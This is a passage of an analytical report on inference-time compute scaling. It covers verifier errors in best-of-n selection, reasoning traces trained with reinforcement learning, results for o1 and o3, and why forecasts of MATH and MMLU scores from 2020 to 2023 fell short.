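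### The ceiling set by false acceptances

Even a small error rate in the verifier can cause the gap between coverage and accuracy. Suppose each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 samples, it would accept about 100 correct answers and about 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. An accepted answer picked at random is then right about half the time, and drawing more samples doesn't change that proportion.

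Iyengar gives the exact formula for this selection rule. Let a be the probability that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. With N samples:

accuracy = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N. For a question with p = 1% and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer, the formula gives:

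| Samples | No wrong answers accepted | 0.1% of wrong answers accepted | 1% of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% | 44% |
| 250 | 92% | 85% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 91% | 50% |

With few samples, the imperfect verifiers do almost as well as the perfect one, but they fall behind as the number of samples grows, especially on the hardest questions. If p is 0.1% and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, accuracy can't exceed about 9%. Yet once the easier questions are solved, further gains in coverage come from these hard ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) confirms the pattern by having human experts recheck answers that had passed a verifier. The more samples it had taken to find a passing answer, the more likely that answer was to be wrong.

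*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the loss by adding errors to a verifier's verdicts. The experiment used 512 GSM8K questions, with 32 samples each from a model of about one billion parameters. With a perfect verifier, accuracy was 77.2%, equal to coverage. It fell to 53.1% when 10% of the verdicts were flipped at random, and to 28.7% when 30% were flipped. At 50%, accuracy was 21.1%, no better than picking a sample at random. A verifier that checked only the answer's format also did no better than random picking.

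If a verifier gives scores instead of a yes or no, more samples can reduce accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues saw their 6B model improve up to about 400 samples and then decline, probably because a larger search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, derived the same behaviour in a solvable statistical model. Error keeps falling as samples are added if the judge's preferences are close enough to the truth, but otherwise it starts rising beyond some number of samples. They also observed such a best number in experiments on GSM8K with language models as judges.

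### Proofs, unit tests and model judges

Selection is most reliable for formal proofs. In a language such as Lean, a program checks every step, so a wrong proof doesn't pass. If the checker runs out of time on a valid proof, the only consequence is that more samples are needed. For tasks of this kind, the score rises with coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct.

Unit tests check only some inputs, so incorrect solutions can pass them. Li and colleagues took 50 problems from each of several programming benchmarks and examined solutions that had passed all the tests. They judged 30% of these solutions wrong on HumanEval and 62% wrong on the first version of their own benchmark. The figure for their benchmark fell to 4% after they added many more tests and dropped problems with too few. Early pass@k scores on programming benchmarks are therefore somewhat too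 high, even as measures of coverage. Tests can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 problems in Li and colleagues' improved benchmark rejected some solutions that the benchmark lists as correct.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines whether a weaker model can catch up with a stronger one by trying until it passes such tests. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval's original tests to choose the answer and a much larger set of tests to score it. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Several models would not have matched a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. When Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each wrong answer, set at four times the reward for a right one, the best number of samples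 was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if compute cost nothing. These results qualify Brown and colleagues' finding that cheap models with many samples can beat expensive ones, because that finding assumed that the tests were right.

Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite trend on the same benchmark. Wrong programs passed HumanEval's tests 1.5% of the time when they came from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of the time when they came from GPT-4o. The results differ because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes are subtler and pass more often, but it makes far fewer of them. For example, if a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of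 the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

When answers are in ordinary language, the verifier is usually another model, and models tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Asking for nine verdicts instead of one therefore changed accuracy on MATH-500 by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, it raised accuracy by as much as 4.8 points. The choice of verifier had a larger effect, but no verifier was best on both benchmarks. A score that combines many judges and reward models reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, it reached about 43%, less than a single judge.

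Training a selector for a particular task can still recover much of the loss. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares a trained selector with majority voting on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles where the 32 samples included both right and wrong answers, majority voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the trained selector.

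The ceiling also affects how forecasters should extend a curve. Iyengar fitted a power law to results from small numbers of samples and used it to predict accuracy at up to 8,192 samples. With a simulated verifier that accepted some wrong answers, the power law kept rising after the real curve had flattened. It missed by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the formula with a ceiling. With real unit tests on contest problems, the power law missed by 2.8 points and the formula with a ceiling by 2.1. The power law was slightly more accurate for coverage alone, which has no such ceiling. It was also more accurate for software agents when the system returned the attempt with the highest verifier score, although those predictions covered only up to 16 attempts.

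## Longer reasoning traces

Voting and best-of-n choose among finished answers, so no sample can draw on a useful step in another. A model can instead use the same compute for one long answer, where each step can build on the results of earlier steps.

### Serial and parallel compute

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, each working on the output of the one before. This limits how many dependent steps the model can compute before it has to choose a token. Llama 3's largest model has 126 layers, so a calculation that needs 1,000 layers in a row doesn't fit into one pass. The model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results, because each new token goes back in at the first layer and the next pass can continue from there.

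An answer of T tokens from a model with L layers can contain a chain of up to T × L dependent layers. In a model with 126 layers, the longest possible chain is 63,000 layers for a 500-token answer and about four million for a 32,000-token answer. Generating 64 of the short answers takes about as much compute as generating the long one, but the longest possible chain is still 63,000 layers.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish sequential from parallel scaling. They expected sequential scaling to work better because later calculations can build on earlier ones. But parallel samples have a practical advantage because many chips can generate them at the same time, while a model has to write a long trace in order.

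A long trace can amount to repeated sampling. *e3* (Setlur, Yang et al., 2025) analyses a simplified setting in which a trace is a series of independent attempts, and the model checks each one perfectly and stops at the first correct one. A trace of n attempts then does exactly as well as best-of-n sampling with a perfect verifier. Serial compute does better only if the model uses earlier attempts to improve later ones, or if the problem needs a longer chain of reasoning than a short answer can hold. If the model can't check its own answers, extra attempts bring little benefit.

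### From prompts to reinforcement learning

In 2022, researchers got models to write out their steps by giving them worked examples or telling them to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, uses step-by-step reasoning during training as well as at test time, according to ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks.

OpenAI didn't publish its method, but it did say that it had used reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reached similar scores in January 2025 with R1, a model that anyone can download. In its common form, reinforcement learning for reasoning repeats three steps:

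1. The model writes several traces for a problem with a known answer, up to a maximum length.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program makes the tokens in the better-rewarded traces more probable and the tokens in the others less probable.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so the developer doesn't have to specify how to reason. If traces that include a check or a second attempt reach the correct answer more often, the model learns to write more of them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists the habits o1 learned this way: correcting its mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones and changing its approach when one fails.

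Reinforcement learning doesn't lengthen traces on every task. Setlur and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the number puzzle Countdown and on multiplication of long numbers. The model was better at checking a Countdown equation than at finding one, but poor at checking a product. On Countdown, its traces grew longer, and its accuracy rose as the maximum length in training went from 512 to 2,048 tokens. On multiplication, its accuracy levelled off and its traces stayed well below the maximum. Reinforcement learning did lengthen the multiplication traces when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on multiplication traces that included checks.

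They also found that training needs to penalise failed traces. When they used only the updates from correct traces, the model tried fewer different equations on Countdown, and more of its answers to mathematics problems ended in a repeating string of tokens.

OpenAI's results on AIME 2024 show how much the trained models had gained:

| Model | One sample | Majority vote over 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
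| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Ranking 1,000 samples from o1 with a learned scoring function raised the score to 93%, so parallel sampling can add to the gains from longer traces. Voting alone did little for GPT-4o, which still scored far below a single answer from o1. However, o1 had both longer traces and better training than GPT-4o, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

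The gains were also uneven across subjects. With one attempt per question, o1 answered 92.8% of the physics questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, compared with 59.5% for GPT-4o. On the biology questions, accuracy rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%. This may be because physics questions need longer chains of calculation, while biology questions depend more on recall.

### Forcing traces to be shorter or longer

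Muennighoff and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning trace while keeping the model fixed. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,000 hard questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. This raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, those chips can perform about 2.5e19 FLOP in that time, or a hundred-thousandth of PaLM's training compute. Adding this much compute would barely change a forecast based on training compute, although the traces came from another model with its own large training run.

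To shorten a trace, the researchers' software inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model had to answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen one, the software blocked that marker and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question and counted three.

The AIME score rose as the reasoning traces grew longer, from traces cut off at a few thousand tokens or fewer to traces extended to an average of 7,320. Forcing the model to continue when it would have stopped raised the score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of only two of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The same technique added three points on GPQA Diamond and 0.4 points on MATH-500. On AIME, the gain levelled off after the software had blocked the end marker six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

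### Reading a chart with a logarithmic compute axis

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its AIME accuracy, one against training compute and one against test-time compute. Both have a logarithmic horizontal axis without numbers. Epoch AI argues that the training axis probably shows only the compute for reinforcement learning, because to show total training compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with very incomplete pre-training.

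On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples of compute. A straight line on such a chart has the form:

score = a + b × log10(compute)

Here b is the number of percentage points gained from ten times as much compute. To gain d points, a tester has to multiply compute by 10^(d/b), whatever the starting point. In OpenAI's test-time chart, accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% over about two orders of magnitude, so b is about 30. Each ten-point gain then takes about 2.15 times as much compute as the model was already using:

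| Score | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (amount for 20% = 1) | 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 | 22 | 46 | 100 |

The first ten points take 1.2 units of extra compute, and the last ten take 54. On a linear axis, this line would curve and quickly flatten.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that repeated sampling produces the same shape. Brown and colleagues' coverage curves for this method also look fairly straight on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80% coverage. So a straight line isn't enough to tell whether a model has learned to reason well or is in effect trying again and again.

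Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but finds little evidence for this in OpenAI's chart. The chart's vertical axis provides some evidence, because it shows the accuracy of a single answer, while Brown and colleagues' curves show coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. Even if the slopes were equal, o1 would not need a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answer from many samples, as brute force would.

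To compare two systems, a tester needs to run both over the same range of compute. A curve shifted to the left means the newer system reaches each score with a constant factor less compute. Ord considers a steeper slope or a higher plateau better evidence of progress, because a steeper slope reduces the compute needed for every further gain and a higher plateau allows scores that were previously unreachable.

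### o3 on ARC-AGI

Curves for o1 and its successor o3 didn't overlap in this way. OpenAI showed a preview of o3 in December 2024, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy. These are the results on 100 private tasks, with costs at a later list price:

| Setting | Samples per task | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
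|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| High compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

The high setting used about 172 times as much compute. Dividing the total tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs. The extra compute therefore went into more samples rather than longer traces, which also explains why the time per task rose only about elevenfold. The added compute reduced the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, or about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

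The larger jump was from GPT-4o, which scored 5%, to o3's low setting. ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to these scores. But OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Ord adds that even the low setting used more than ten times as much inference compute as o1's low setting, so the published points don't show how much better o3 would be at equal compute.

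These benchmarks are now too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. On AIME 2025, even the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored over 90% with a single answer per question. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, the same model scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

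### Gains beyond the training maximum

Reinforcement learning trains a model on traces up to some maximum length, and the model may or may not benefit from longer traces at test time. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) uses the term "compute extrapolation" for gains that continue beyond the largest amount of compute per task in training. Without it, a model trained on traces of up to 100,000 tokens improves up to that length but gains nothing more from a budget of a million tokens.

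One unusually long training task would distort this definition, so Tillman measures from a point that can be called M. Tasks that used at most M FLOP each account for 99% of the training compute. He then proposes two measures. The ceiling is the multiple of M at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond M with the earlier trend. If f is a curve fitted to the scores at or below M, the slope at a larger amount of compute C is the number p that satisfies:

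measured score = f(M) + p × [f(C) − f(M)]

For example, suppose a model scores 50% at M and the fitted curve predicts 80% at ten times M. If the model scores 65% there, it has made half the predicted gain, and p is 0.5. A model that did not extrapolate at all would still score 50%, and its p would be 0.

Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 stopped improving beyond the maximum compute per task used in their training, and that laboratories began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before his essay, perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders can't easily check this for the leading models because laboratories don't publish how much compute each training task used. Setlur and colleagues' results support him for open models from the first half of 2025. They ran several of these models on AIME 2025 with up to 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times the training limits, and found almost no gain between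 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu et al., 2026) gives two reasons for this. During training, a trace earns a reward only if it finishes within the maximum length, so the model learns to stop by then. If it continues past that length, it has to extend a trace longer than any it saw in training, and it tends to become wordy and repeat itself. The paper reports that earlier training methods extended the useful trace length to about three or four times the maximum used in training.

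Their own method avoids very long traces. The model reasons for a limited number of tokens and writes a summary of one or two paragraphs. The software then deletes the trace, and the model starts a new round with only the question and the summary. The number of rounds controls the total compute, while each round stays within the length used in training. Short rounds also avoid the extra compute per token that very long texts require.

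Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in this way with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Its accuracy on HMMT problems from November 2025 rose from 40% at 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% at 512,000, which is 32 times the training budget. Its accuracy on the olympiad problems in IMO-AnswerBench rose from 41% at 16,000 tokens to 58% at 256,000. The gains were roughly 20 and 14 points, respectively, for each tenfold increase in tokens. The factor of 32 may overstate the extrapolation somewhat, because some training problems came with stored summaries of reasoning from earlier rounds. Even so, the results show that a small model's accuracy can keep rising far beyond its training budget if the software around it manages the text well.

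How far the gains continue probably depends on the task. Tillman expects higher ceilings in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can check whether it is making progress. Setlur and colleagues' small experiments fit this. Models trained on Countdown with budgets of about 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving at 8 to 16 times those budgets. On multiplication, where the model was poor at checking its work, 16 times the compute added at most two points.

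Ruiloba Portilla finds that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. This growth doesn't prove compute extrapolation, because laboratories may have trained newer models on longer traces. If a model's gains stop at a known length, a forecaster can predict its score at that length and ignore larger budgets. If the gains continue, the forecaster has to state a budget. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit changes the measured ability of AI agents.

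### When longer traces lower accuracy

Extra reasoning can also make answers worse. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) used the "Wait" technique on eight models when they were about to stop reasoning and translate. The traces grew, often by 100 to 200 tokens, but translation quality fell in 55 of 64 comparisons (eight models, four quality measures and two token budgets). A model can't easily check a translation against a known target, which may be why further reasoning didn't help.

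Longer traces can also make mathematical reasoning less accurate. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares several versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after up to eight forced extensions. The version trained with the paper's own method performed better than the others with two, four and six extensions, but its accuracy dipped at eight. Another version, fine-tuned on correct traces, lost accuracy throughout.

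In these experiments, the software inserts a word that pushes models to continue past the point where they would have stopped, so the results don't show that a model does worse when it writes a long trace without being pushed. Comparing long and short traces across different questions wouldn't show this either, since models tend to write more on harder questions and to get more of them wrong. Comparing traces for the same question is more informative. Parascandolo and colleagues got better results by giving shorter traces more weight in a vote, which suggests that the longer traces were less reliable, at least for the models they tested. Accuracy can therefore peak at a moderate length, and a tester who runs a model only at its largest token budget may miss its best score.

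## Forecasts from 2020 to 2023 and what they left out

Several forecasts of benchmark scores made in these years were far too low. Some of the scores that exceeded them came from models that had answered each question many times, so inference compute is an obvious possible explanation. It explains a good part of the best-known forecasting error, on MATH, but little or nothing of several others.

### The line to 10^35 parameters

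Pessimism about MATH began with the paper that introduced it, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). The researchers collected 12,500 competition problems and set aside 5,000 for testing. They also gave 20 problems to six university students. One who disliked mathematics solved 8 (40%), and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 (90%).

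The best model, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that the score would keep rising in a straight line against the logarithm of the parameter count, and estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Their smallest and largest GPT-2 models are enough to reproduce this figure. The score rose from 5.4% at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% at 1.5 billion, or about 1.28 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The remaining 33.1 points would then take 26 more tenfold increases:

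1.5 × 10^9 × 10^26 ≈ 10^35

By the 2N rule, a model of that size would use 2 × 10^35 FLOP to write a single token, about 400 million times as much as Grok 4's training run. Hendrycks and colleagues called a model that large impractical and concluded that large gains on MATH would need new algorithms. They were warning about relying on scale and didn't predict that scores would stay low.

Their results showed that parameter count was a weak guide to scores. The GPT-2 models had extra training on a large collection of mathematics exercises, and the one with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without that training scored 5.2%, as did the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and eight solved problems in its prompt.

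In these tests, the models wrote only a final answer, and GPT-3's could be at most 20 tokens long. For GPT-2, the software used beam search, keeping the 20 most probable partial answers at each step and returning the best complete one. Beam search takes more compute than greedy decoding, but it doesn't let the model write down intermediate results.

Hendrycks and colleagues did test a form of extra inference compute. When they had the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 write a full solution before its answer, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that an early mistake led to further mistakes, and expected written solutions to become useful once models wrote more reliably. Their finding was correct for GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained with far less than the roughly 1e23 FLOP at which Wei and colleagues later saw written steps begin to help. A curve fitted to such small models couldn't have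 included that benefit.

Minerva passed 40% fifteen months later, in June 2022. Its 62B and 540B models both needed majority voting over many sampled answers to do so. The straight-line extrapolation was too low even without voting. It predicts about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, but Minerva 540B scored 33.6% with one answer. The line would not reach that score until about 10^30 parameters.

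Most of that failure came from training data. Lewkowycz and colleagues report that PaLM 540B scored 8.8% on MATH, which is close to the line. Further training on technical text turned PaLM into Minerva, adding only about 3% to its training compute but raising its score with one answer per problem by 24.8 points. The comparison with the line is rough because Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned their GPT-2 models on MATH's training problems, whereas PaLM was given only a few examples in its prompt. Still, a forecast based on parameter count or total training compute could not have predicted such a large gain from so little added training.

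### The forecast of 12.7% for June 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the MATH paper, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. Their combined forecast for MATH in 2022 was 12.7%. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely.

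Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on June 30, 2022, the day the forecast came due. If the paper had appeared a day later, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast would have been too high. The forecasters also predicted 52% for 2025, so much of their error was in the timing, by roughly three years.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range its forecasters could give, which may have made them look more certain than they were. But Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters who did not have this limit, also expected slower progress. Steinhardt paid them about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they gave only about a one in four chance that it would be above 50.3%.

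The table shows where the 50.3% came from:

| Score on MATH | Result | Difference from the 12.7% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best published score before Minerva | 6.9% | −5.8 points |
| PaLM 540B, one answer | 8.8% | −3.9 points |
| Minerva 540B, one answer | 33.6% | +20.9 points |
| Minerva 540B, vote over 64 answers | 50.3% | +37.6 points |

With one answer per problem, the forecast would have missed by 20.9 points. Voting added the other 16.7 points, or 44% of the 37.6-point miss. The single-answer score of 33.6% would still have surprised the forecasters, who thought even 20% very unlikely. OpenAI's davinci-002, then its latest public model, also beat the forecast with one answer, scoring 19.1% in Google's tests.

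The figure of 44% depends on the order in which one adds the improvements, and neither order is the right one, because each improvement increases the other's effect. The table adds technical data first, so voting acts on a model that is already good at mathematics. Voting first would probably have gained less. For Minerva 8B, which scored 14.1% with one answer, voting multiplied the score by 1.8. If voting had done the same for PaLM 540B, it would have raised the score from 8.8% to about 16%, a gain of 7 points. Voting would then account for only about a fifth of the miss, and technical data for the remaining 34 points or so.

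Minerva also used some extra inference compute to reach 33.6%. It wrote out its reasoning in up to 512 tokens, about 25 times as many as GPT-3 could use for its answers in the MATH paper. With 64 answers, the limit rises to about 33,000 tokens, more than 1,600 times GPT-3's limit. Whatever the written steps added to the score is therefore part of both the 20.9 points and inference compute's total contribution.

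Professional forecasters like those at Hypermind combine past rates of change, similar cases, expert opinion and their own sense of what could surprise them, rather than using an equation that could be missing a term. To predict 50.3%, they would have had to expect that within a year someone would train a very large model on technical text, have it write out its solutions, and take its most common answer. Of the early results on repeated sampling, only those for Codex had appeared by the time the contest closed at the end of September 2021.

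### Misses without voting

Forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. The Hypermind forecast for June 2022 was 57.1%, but DeepMind's Chinchilla had reached 67.5% in March without voting over multiple answers. The result was again far outside the range that forecasters thought likely. Because models gave one short answer to each question, this error suggests that inference compute was not the main thing missing from the forecasts.

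Chinchilla scored higher than its larger predecessor, Gopher, while using about a quarter as much inference compute per token. Gopher had already beaten the forecast in December 2021, with 60.0%, and Chinchilla added 7.5 points. The gain came from a better division of the training budget between parameters and data.

Voting could have raised the MMLU record further. On the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the benchmark, Chinchilla scored 54.9%, while Minerva 540B scored 63.9% with one answer and 75.0% with a vote over 16 answers. Using Minerva's voted answers for those subjects and Chinchilla's answers for the rest would have raised the total by 6.7 points, to about 74.2%, with 3.7 of those points coming from voting. No laboratory had published such a combination, so it did not contribute to the forecast miss.

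The other two benchmarks in the contest tested video recognition and the ability to recognize images despite small, deliberately misleading changes. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on the video benchmark but somewhat slower on the image benchmark, so the forecasts were not all too pessimistic.

Hypermind's forecasts for the following year offer a further check, because by then everyone could read the Minerva paper:

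| Benchmark and date | Forecast | Best score | Miss | Did the best score use voting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points | Yes |
| MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | 69.6% | 5.5 points | Yes |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points | No |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 points | No |

The forecast error on MATH shrank by 32 points, as one would expect if voting and technical data had surprised the forecasters, although the starting score was also much higher and left less room for error. The error on MMLU grew. GPT-4 scored 86.4% with five examples in the prompt and one answer per question, a result OpenAI got mainly through a larger and better training run. The forecast was also below the 74.2% that a combination of existing models could already have reached.

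Predictions about practical skills went wrong in a similar way. In mid-2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when AI would be able to do various tasks. Planned Obsolescence reports that the experts expected it to take years for AI to write an essay for a high school history class or answer simple factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. These systems gave one answer at a time, and there is no simple way to take a majority vote over essays.

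### What the forecasts took as inputs

Most forecasting methods of the time did not include inference compute, although this omission doesn't explain every miss. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) plotted the scores of eight models from the GPT-3 paper, on 11 kinds of task, against each model's loss. Finnveden fitted straight lines and S-curves, then used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to convert loss into parameters, training tokens and training FLOP. Finnveden found that near-perfect scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more training compute, and that five or six would more likely than not be enough.

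Finnveden treated inference only as an expense in this extrapolation. At the time, OpenAI charged one cent for about 250 tokens from GPT-3. Finnveden assumed that the price would rise in proportion to model size and marked the size at which one word would cost a cent, because such prices could limit a model's usefulness for small tasks. At GPT-3's own price, 40 answers of 500 tokens would have cost 80 cents per question. A user might well have paid that for a better answer, but the extrapolation leaves out how much the extra spending could raise a model's score.

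In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies when AI will transform the economy, used a different kind of input. As Finnveden summarises it, the central model has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations per second the human brain performs, and add an order of magnitude because artificial networks are probably less efficient.
2. Convert that speed into a number of parameters.
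3. Use scaling laws to estimate how many training examples a network of that size needs.
4. Multiply by the compute per example, which depends on how long a task has to run before one can tell whether a change to the network has helped.

Cotra's calculation therefore includes the compute that a model uses while running, but only to set the model's size. It doesn't account for the possibility that a smaller model could make up the difference by working longer on each task.

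Epoch AI's 2023 study of benchmark predictability also used only parameters and training data as inputs. Tests on past data showed that average performance across tasks was moderately predictable. Predictions for individual tasks were less accurate, though still better than chance or using each task's average score. The predictions in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) covered a narrower range of models, and OpenAI had more control over their training. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its pass rate on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth. Both predictions used training compute as the input. The pass rate is the chance that a single sampled program passes the tests, so OpenAI had fixed the protocol at one attempt.

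The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) relied on judgement instead of a formula. AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events of all kinds, made forecasts and discussed their disagreements. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be 55% or lower. OpenAI had reached 69.6% by June 2023. The experts expected higher scores, possibly because some knew about Minerva when they answered. After the discussion, their median forecast for 2024 was 80%.

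The tournament's participants may have underestimated training compute as well. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence objected in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A forecaster who expects too little spending on training will predict scores that are too low, even with a perfect formula for how scores depend on compute. Someone who looks only at the final scores could easily mistake this error for a missing input.

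### Two forecasts that counted inference compute

Some forecasters did take extra inference compute into account. In July 2022, less than three weeks after the Minerva paper, Steinhardt and his research group forecast performance on MATH for June 2023. They listed possible improvements and estimated how many points each might add. The largest was a better way to choose among sampled answers than a majority vote. They could easily imagine this adding 8 points and thought up to 25 was possible.

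The upper figure came from comparing voting with coverage. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that on at least 68% of the problems, one or more of Minerva 62B's 256 samples had both the right answer and sound reasoning. A perfect method for choosing among the samples could therefore have beaten voting by about 25 points with the same model. By contrast, Steinhardt expected about 5 points from more mathematical training data, 3 to 5 from better prompts for written reasoning, 4 from a better balance of parameters and training data, and about 2 from a larger model. He also considered past rates of progress and the crowd forecast on Metaculus, and settled on a median of 73%, with a 10% chance of less than 55% and a 10% chance of more than 90%.

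The actual score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. OpenAI researchers achieved it by fine-tuning GPT-4 on mathematics and using majority voting. They also trained a verifier to select answers, which beat voting by about 10 points, about the gain Steinhardt had found easy to imagine from better selection. The higher score didn't count because the verifier's training data broke the rules of the forecasting question.

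He later estimated what had made up the difference. He thought the most important change, worth about 8 points, was that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on its own step-by-step solutions, keeping only those with correct answers. He attributed another 11 points to GPT-4's larger size, better balance of parameters and data, and larger training set, and subtracted one because OpenAI had used less specialised mathematical text. These are guesses, since OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size or training data. They suggest that his total was right partly because training contributed more than he had allowed for, which offset an expected gain that the rules excluded. His forecast for MMLU, which relied mainly on better training, also held up, and the result fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast.

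Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) covers inference compute more explicitly than any other forecast from this period. It extended Cotra's approach to estimate when AI could do practically all cognitive work, and how long AI would take to get there after it could do a fifth of that work. Davidson measured training runs in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that full automation would require a training run of 1e36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms.

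Davidson then allowed for a trade-off between training compute and inference compute, which he called runtime compute. He cited AlphaCode, Codex, and the verifier from Cobbe et al. as evidence. For example, he suggested that developers might make up for a training run ten times too small by using a hundred times as much runtime compute.

Davidson argued that a world able to carry out a 1e36 FLOP training run would have a great deal of compute left over for running the model. He assumed that one copy would need 1e16 FLOP per second, so the training compute alone would be enough to run about three trillion copies for a year. His own estimate, which relies on some further assumptions, is about ten trillion copies at once. Developers could therefore use far more compute on each task and would not have to wait for the full training run. He guessed that this could reduce the training compute needed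 by one to three orders of magnitude, and possibly more.

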